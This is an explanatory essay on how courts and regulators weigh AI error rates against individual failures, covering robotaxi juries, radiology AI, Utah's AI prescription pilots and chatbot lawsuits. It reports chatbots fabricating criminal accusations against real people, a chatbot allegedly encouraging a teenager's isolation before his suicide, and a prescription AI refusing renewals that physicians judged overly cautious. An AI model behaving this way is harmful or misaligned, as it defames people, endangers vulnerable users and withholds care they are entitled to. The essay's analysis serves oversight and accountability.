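Companies may already be paying for this reaction. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, describe a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco in 2017. The police report put the fault on the motorcyclist alone, but he sued and General Motors settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if the car had been an ordinary one.

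People can also blame those who had no control over the machine. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found across seven experiments with 2,668 participants that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than taxi passengers, because they expected the occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examined the same problem with generative AI. It asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. A third assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The jurors moved much of the system's share to the victim and the user, which could reduce what the victim recovers. Koopman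 and Widen's computer-driver rule would avoid this by making the manufacturer responsible for whatever the computer did.

### Telling jurors the error rate

Few experiments have given mock jurors a machine's error rate and measured whether it changed their verdict on one case. A study in *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, did so with radiologists. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing something on a scan. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. These are the results for four of them in the case of a missed brain bleed:

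| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and here is its error rate | About 33% |

Providing the error rate lowered the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points. Even if each group had only 130 people, chance would rarely produce a fall that large. Jurors can evidently use an overall statistic when they judge a single case.

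It is less clear that jurors used this information well. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that learning it makes errors gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. That makes sense when the AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not. When both missed it, learning that the AI makes errors should reduce sympathy for the radiologist, because a miss by an excellent program is evidence that the bleed was hard to see, while a miss by a poor program is very little evidence of that.

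The choice of statistic matters too. The researchers gave the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain an abnormality. Suppose 300 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and a program catches 240 of them, misses 60, and correctly clears 8,730 healthy scans. Its false omission rate is 60 ÷ 8,790, or about 0.7%, even though it misses 20% of the bleeds. A lawyer could truthfully present either number, and jurors would probably react to them very differently.

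The study also put a human defendant on trial and gave jurors the machine's record. A manufacturer defending a robotaxi would cite the car's own record, and a good record could backfire by making jurors expect more of the car. A South Korean experiment with 6,200 participants tests something close to this. Its registry entry, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), describes traffic cases in which the automated car predicts and avoids accidents either as well as human drivers or better than they do. The entry lists the experiment as completed in March 2026 but gives no results.

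Jurors also respond to evidence of care in the particular case. In a 2026 follow-up to the *NEJM AI* study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed while using AI. Nearly 75% found a failure of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it twice, though the mistake and the harm were the same.

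People also don't reject a decision just because a machine recommended it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonably a doctor had acted when a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The 1,202 American laypeople gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) were almost the same. The 248 German physicians and 1,358 German laypeople in the study also preferred the doctor who accepted standard advice.

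Jurors do less well when they have to work out a rate themselves. Marchant and Bazzi describe an experiment by Viscusi and Zeckhauser in which people eligible for jury service compared two chemical companies. One had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000. Participants judged them equally reckless, although the first had five times the accident rate. Viscusi and Zeckhauser called this denominator blindness.

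Marchant and Bazzi expect it to help makers of automated cars, whose accidents should be few. But it could hurt a company with a large fleet. Waymo's published rate implies that its cars have had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. A new company whose cars drove five million miles and crashed as often as human drivers do would have had about 19. A juror who ignored mileage would think Waymo nearly ten times worse, even though its crash rate is less than a fifth of the new company's.

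### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Radiologists face an especially clear form of it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. Crash video creates the same problem, because jurors who know that a child is about to run out will watch the gap between the parked cars. Marchant and Bazzi report that jurors remain biased even after a judge warns them against hindsight.

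Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rated the same medical decision more harshly when the patient died than when the patient recovered, though the doctor had the same information in both cases. Both biases can hurt a company that releases an update after sound testing. Jurors may overestimate how foreseeable a later crash was, and they may condemn the release because somebody got hurt.

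These biases don't explain why people treat machines more harshly than human drivers, because jurors judge human drivers after the crash too. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* varied the severity of a crash for 396 participants and found no difference in blame between severe and mild crashes for any type of vehicle, except that participants blamed the government more for severe ones. Hindsight may still harm the maker of a learned system more, as Marchant and Bazzi argue, because the system's crashes tend to involve odd situations that nobody anticipated but that look obvious afterwards.

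### What turns jurors against a manufacturer

Marchant, a law professor, and Bazzi, a computer scientist, list five factors that make jurors less sympathetic to a manufacturer. One is hindsight, another is dread of new technology that people neither understand nor control, and the other three concern the company's conduct.

In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to punish a company that had done a cost-benefit analysis of a safety feature than one that had not. They also punished the company more when its analysis used the higher and more appropriate value for a human life. This is awkward because a jury may punish a company for writing down the same comparison it must get right to pass the risk-utility test.

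People react badly when something meant to protect them hurts them instead, a response known as betrayal aversion. In one study, people were willing to double their risk of dying in a car crash, fire or illness to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them. Marchant and Bazzi warn that companies risk a backlash later if they hint at zero deaths from self-driving cars. They add that even truthful safety claims raise expectations, but careful companies can't easily avoid making them because better safety is the main reason to accept the cars.

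Concealing a known problem or failing to act on it is perhaps the biggest risk factor for punitive damages. Jurors have as good a reason to punish this conduct as California's regulators had to punish Cruise.

A manufacturer benefits from evidence that its cars reduce crashes overall and from compliance with credible safety standards. Compliance may help more, because jurors can compare the company's conduct in the case before them with the standards.

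### How much safer people want machines to be

Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed people in China and found that they would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about 100 times as safe, according to Marchant and Bazzi. Waymo, at about 5.6 times as safe for injury crashes, is slightly above the first threshold and far below the second. The tenfold rule that Families for Safe Streets proposed in 2026 falls between the two. Showing a hundredfold improvement in serious-injury crashes would take about 1.4 billion miles without one.

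The demand for a car safer than the average driver is partly reasonable. People who never drive drunk, tired or distracted would be less safe in a car that only matched the average driver. Official figures on impaired driving suggest they would need a car about twice as safe as average to be as safe as they are now. But most drivers think they are better than average, including many who are not, so some of the margin they ask for comes from overestimating their own driving.

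That still falls far short of a factor of 100. Paul Slovic and colleagues, whom Rachlinski and Wistrich quote, argued in 1982 that people care about features of a risk that statistical summaries leave out, such as whether they chose it, whether they can control it, and whether the people who bear it also share the benefits. A pedestrian who never rides in robotaxis can understand the crash figures and still want a large margin before accepting a danger imposed on them for someone else's profit, and more data would not show that they are wrong.

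### Telling mistakes from values

Some of the participants' choices in these experiments were mistakes by almost any standard. Dietvorst's participants wanted to earn more but chose the forecaster likely to earn them less. The people who compared the chemical companies were given the number of trips but ignored it.

The extra fault that judges assigned to the driverless taxi is harder to classify. They knew that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates, but glare that caused an error in one driverless taxi might cause the same error across the whole fleet, and a judge could reasonably count that against the company.

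Concern about who controls a risk may explain the survey results. It does not explain the judges' result, because the pedestrian had no more control over the human taxi driver than over the computer and had not agreed to the risk from either.

Awarding more for the same injury when a machine was driving is the clearest error in the judges' study, and probably the easiest to prevent. If a company has admitted liability and only damages remain to be decided, jurors don't need to know whether a person or a machine was driving, and a judge could withhold that from them.

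## Medical systems and language models

Regulators usually approve diagnostic software based on its average accuracy, while courts judge malpractice one patient at a time. Robotaxis face a similar split, but in medicine a doctor usually stands between the software and the patient. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are harder to judge either way because there is no agreed method for counting their uses or failures.

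### A better test that misses different patients

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A regulator needs both, because software that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. In the trial reported in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018), the program achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in about 800 patients, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The FDA therefore authorised the program knowing that it had missed about one in eight of the patients who had the disease.

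Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 200 of them have a tumour. Doctors have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a new program has 90% and 92%. The program raises fewer false alarms (784 against 980) and finds 20 more tumours, but it doesn't find all the ones that doctors find:

| Patients with a tumour | Doctor finds it | Doctor misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program finds it | 148 | 32 | 180 |
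| Program misses it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If a hospital replaced its doctors with the program, 32 patients would gain an earlier diagnosis and 12 would lose one. Each of the 12 could find an expert to testify that a doctor would have seen the tumour. The 12 might also have something in common, such as a rare type of tumour, that the overall figures don't show.

Unlike a robotaxi company, the hospital can use both the doctor and the program. If it followed up every scan that either one flagged, it would miss only eight tumours. It would also have more false alarms, between 980 and 1,764, depending on how much the two sets of false alarms overlap. These figures assume that doctors keep reading scans as carefully once they can see the program's answer.

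Whether the 12 win in court depends largely on what other doctors do. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that a malpractice jury asks whether a professional departed from customary practice, not what a reasonable person would have done. If competent doctors still read every scan themselves, a doctor who relied on the program alone broke with custom, and the 12 have a good claim. Once relying on the program is normal, the same doctor has followed custom and the 12 will probably lose, even though the program's error rate is the same.

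Selbst (2020) warned in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI tools may reduce the number of injuries, but that the people still injured will often be unable to recover damages, because their injuries become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" rather than anybody's fault. A doctor can hardly be called careless for missing an error in a pattern that no human can see. Selbst still wants doctors to answer for how they use their tools, since otherwise they could escape their duty of care by buying more advanced ones.

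Choi instead considers the developers, and thinks strict liability suits them for now, partly because society doesn't yet depend on their services. He thinks courts should later move to a malpractice or ordinary negligence standard. But strict liability is harder to apply to a missed disease than to a crash, because the program did not cause the tumour. A court would still have to decide how much sooner the patient would otherwise have been treated. The eight patients whom doctors would also have missed might not have been treated any sooner.

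### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has approved a pilot that moves from checking each case to checking averages on a schedule. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that its AI would issue first prescriptions for acne there. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
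|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two of them approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

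Meeting these targets is weak evidence about rare harms. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If no serious events occurred in stage one, that would be little evidence of how safe the AI is alone, because physicians could stop a bad prescription. After 500 patients in stage two without a serious event, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167.

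That figure would be alarming for blood thinners, but it is easier to accept here because the state has kept the AI's operating domain narrow. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it.

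Stage three is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If one prescription in 100 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a wrong one. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%. Reviewing every side effect helps catch mistakes that patients notice, but a skin cancer that the app overlooked might not cause a side effect.

Patients can still sue over a single mistake at any stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also states that it is not a state endorsement. Nolla's average record earns it lighter supervision but doesn't protect it from an injured patient's claim.

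Whether a system meets a target such as 95% agreement also depends on how people count agreement. Since January 2026, Utah has let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure to 97%, enough to meet a 95% target.

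The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Across both kinds of decision, a single physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The company says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That might improve agreement, but it could also replace some needless referrals with wrong renewals, which are more dangerous.

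Doctronic's plan reviews each group of medicines separately, a good feature that Nolla's published stages lack, so a good record with cholesterol drugs cannot lead to lighter checks for asthma drugs. Its physicians review the first 250 requests in each group before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, Nonalgorithmic reports, citing data that the company gave the state. Doctronic says there were no adverse events, but even 600 renewals without an adverse event would not rule out a rate of one in 200. According to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot, but outside testers had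 found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It objected that the state had launched the pilot without consulting the board, though it could not point to a poor safety record. The objection is reasonable when a system has almost no record, because expert review of the design is then most of the available evidence. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board.

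### Why chatbots have no crash rate

All four numbers in a robotaxi's relative risk are in doubt for a chatbot.

Language models have no equivalent of miles driven. An analyst could count messages, conversations, users or hours, and the choice changes the failure rate. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a single conversation of 200 messages, its failure rate is 0.5% by message and 100% by conversation. A chatbot that spreads its advice over many short messages would look safer per message than one that gives the same advice all at once.

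The human benchmark is unclear too. A robotaxi replaces a person driving the same streets, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have phoned a nurse, searched the web, asked a friend or done nothing. Each alternative gives a different benchmark, and nobody records how often friends give bad medical advice.

Traffic harms fall into a few categories that police already use. A language model can produce a false accusation, write insecure software, encourage a delusion or help a criminal. Combining these harms into one total would require someone to decide how many software flaws are as bad as one ruined reputation.

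How users phrase their requests also affects whether a chatbot makes errors. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the journalist Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT in May 2023 and got an accurate summary. The same day, he started a new conversation and gave it only the document's web address. That version of ChatGPT could not open web pages and at first told him so, but it then invented a summary. An error rate for summaries would therefore depend on how many users paste in text and how many give only a link. Some users also try to make a chatbot fail, and it isn't obvious whether an error rate should include their attempts.

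Researchers can still measure performance on a narrow task. They could give the same 1,000 legal questions to a chatbot and to junior lawyers, and count how often each cites a case that doesn't exist. The ratio of the two rates would be a relative risk, but only for that task and that way of asking.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The summary ChatGPT invented for Riehl described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner, of embezzling money from a foundation. The real complaint was against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl, a friend of Walters, had a copy of it and found within 90 minutes that ChatGPT was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

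Two of the court's reasons were unrelated to error rates. First, Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it produced false information, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The court considered OpenAI's general efforts to reduce mistakes in deciding fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect a developer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the court's finding that OpenAI "leads the AI industry" in attempting to reduce such mistakes. That finding relied on OpenAI's own expert, whom Walters did not try to rebut. Walters also offered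 no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently.

Evidence of a company's effort to reduce errors is weaker than a fleet's crash record, because a company can lead its industry in reducing errors while every product in the industry still makes too many. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it. He adds that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind can no longer succeed. Relying on warnings is also a problem because the person whose reputation is at stake may never have seen them.

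Since Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As AEI explains, the court required evidence that somebody at the company was aware that this particular output was probably false, not just that ChatGPT sometimes errs. Nobody at OpenAI saw the output before Riehl did. A chatbot's developer can't check each answer in advance the way a newspaper editor can check a story, so it can take care only in building the system. The company can therefore defend itself with its general efforts, even though a public figure must prove what it knew about one answer. It should nearly always win when a public figure sues over a falsehood that appears for the first time.

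### Falsehoods that continue after a complaint

A complaint weakens that defence, because the company then knows about the particular falsehood. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck says he alerted Google in December 2023 that its AI was spreading false claims about him, and complained again in 2024 and 2025. He lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that he says are false, many of them accusing him of crimes.

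In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage it had to accept his allegations as true, and Delaware requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed, so this was not a finding that Google did anything wrong. If the allegations are right, Google can't answer them with a low overall error rate, because the dispute would be about why it failed to stop a known fault for almost two years.

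Even the number of people affected is in doubt. Starbuck says that Google's AI, according to its own output, gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google calls this figure unreliable. The objection is reasonable, because a system that makes false accusations of crimes could also make up the number of users who saw them.

In a preliminary ruling in 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google directly responsible for AI summaries that had linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with another company. The court reasoned that the summaries were Google's own new statements and not just links to other people's pages, UTS (2026) reports. It ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google says it will appeal. An order like this works much like a recall and does not depend on how careful the company was.

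### Suits over self-harm

In other cases, families blame chatbots for a death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive similarly treats software as a product. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

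Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

A count of good responses is a small-scale average, and it is a poor defence if one of the other responses did the harm. OpenAI also reported aggregate figures in October 2025, when it said that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the earlier version. These figures are evidence that the product was improving and that the earlier version often fell short, but they don't measure how the model behaved towards one boy over several months.

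A pattern of failures may be more useful to a court than an overall record or an individual failure. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long conversations. Tests made up of short exchanges would not detect this weakness. A family whose child talked to the chatbot for months could reasonably ask why the company had not tested for it, or ended such conversations sooner.

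### Right once and right every time

Benchmarks usually give a language model one try at each question, which overstates how reliable it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

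A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would score 97% on both measures. The drop means the models sometimes fail questions they usually get right. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, so a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try has an 86% chance of getting all five tries right (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the questions do not represent ordinary use. The gap still matters for judging single failures. Riehl and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat its false accusation and could not. If a system fails only some of the time, a company that reruns the request and gets a good answer has not shown that the original failure was a fluke.

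### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A company would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than once in a million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from fewer tests by estimating how likely each request is to make a model misbehave, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only checking whether it does. They then measure how the highest probability rises as they try more requests, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

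Here is an invented example of the kind of trend they use:

| Requests tried | Highest chance of misbehaviour for any one request |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 million (forecast) | 10⁻² |

Each hundredfold increase in requests halves the exponent in the riskiest request's probability of producing misbehaviour. A company that tried 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no misbehaviour, but the trend implies that ten million requests will include one with a 1% chance of producing it. The forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry.

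The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Someone trying to get past the safeguards will find risky requests faster than the trend predicts, and a new version of the model needs a new forecast. The method is still far better than treating zero failures in 1,000 tests as a failure rate of zero.

### When an average is enough

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average performance over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do damage that nobody can undo before the system is corrected.

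Similar medical programs can differ in whether they should be judged by their overall record or by individual failures. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so next year's screening may catch what this year's missed. If a program misses a brain bleed, there may be no later chance to catch it in time.

The number of failures alone does not settle which side a system is on. Suppose a language model fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times:

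1,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1,000 failures

Suppose a language model fails 1,000 times in a billion uses. If each failure spoils a recipe and wastes $10 of ingredients, the total loss is $10,000, and nobody would withdraw the model for that. If each failure is a wrong drug dose, and one user in ten acts on it, about 100 people are poisoned. A regulator might still allow the service if the same people would otherwise have made more such mistakes, but it should expect the company to look for the cause. Each person poisoned would still have a claim, regardless of the 999,999,000 good answers.

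A service with a billion uses a day would produce those 1,000 failures in one day, and 7,000 if the company needed a week to find and correct the fault. Christiano's condition about retraining is therefore hard to meet for a popular chatbot. A company that lets a known falsehood continue for two years does not meet it, even if each repetition does little damage.

If a single failure could give someone the missing step in making a weapon that kills thousands, the harm can't be averaged over a billion users or offset by good answers elsewhere. Keeping the chance of even one such failure in a billion uses below 1% would require a failure rate under one in 100 billion. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

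Developers therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the model's average behaviour. They can remove the dangerous knowledge, restrict who has access, or require a person to approve any irreversible action. They can also add a second program that checks the model's answers. If the checker also fails once in a million uses, and its failures are unrelated to the model's, the expected number of failures in a billion uses drops from 1,000 to 0.001. But two programs trained on similar data may fail on the same requests. If the checker misses one in ten of the model's failures, 100 of the 1,000 remain.
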